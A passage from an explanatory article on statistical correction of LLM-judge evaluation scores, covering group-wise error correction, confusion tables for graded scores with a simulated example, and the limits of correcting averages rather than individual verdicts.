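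The safest remedy is to label some outputs from every system. If the judge's errors depend on something visible, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long outputs, correcting each group, and averaging the results, weighted by group size. This needs enough labels in each group, and it corrects only for differences the tester thought to look for. No correction can remove errors in the human labels, so if labellers are too lenient, the corrected pass rate will be too high.

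For graded scores, the two error rates become a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to outputs of each true grade. Lee and colleagues tested this correction on simulated review scores with six grades and 200 labelled items. The judge overused the middle of the scale, giving "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 items when the true count was 250. The corrected count was 265, but it varied about five times as much between runs as the uncorrected count. A six-grade table has many more error rates to estimate, so rare grades may need to be merged.

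### Individual verdicts stay wrong

Correcting the average score doesn't change any individual verdict. When the judge in the example scores 1,000 outputs from the 90% system, it accepts 810 sound outputs and 30 defective ones, and rejects 90 sound outputs and 70 defective ones. The formula recovers the 90% pass rate but can't identify which of the 160 rejected outputs are the 90 sound ones.

Correcting the reported scores is enough for a benchmark or a chart of product quality. It doesn't help a student whom the judge has wrongly failed, or a model trained on individual verdicts. Those uses need a judge that makes fewer harmful errors, or a person to check the verdicts that matter most.
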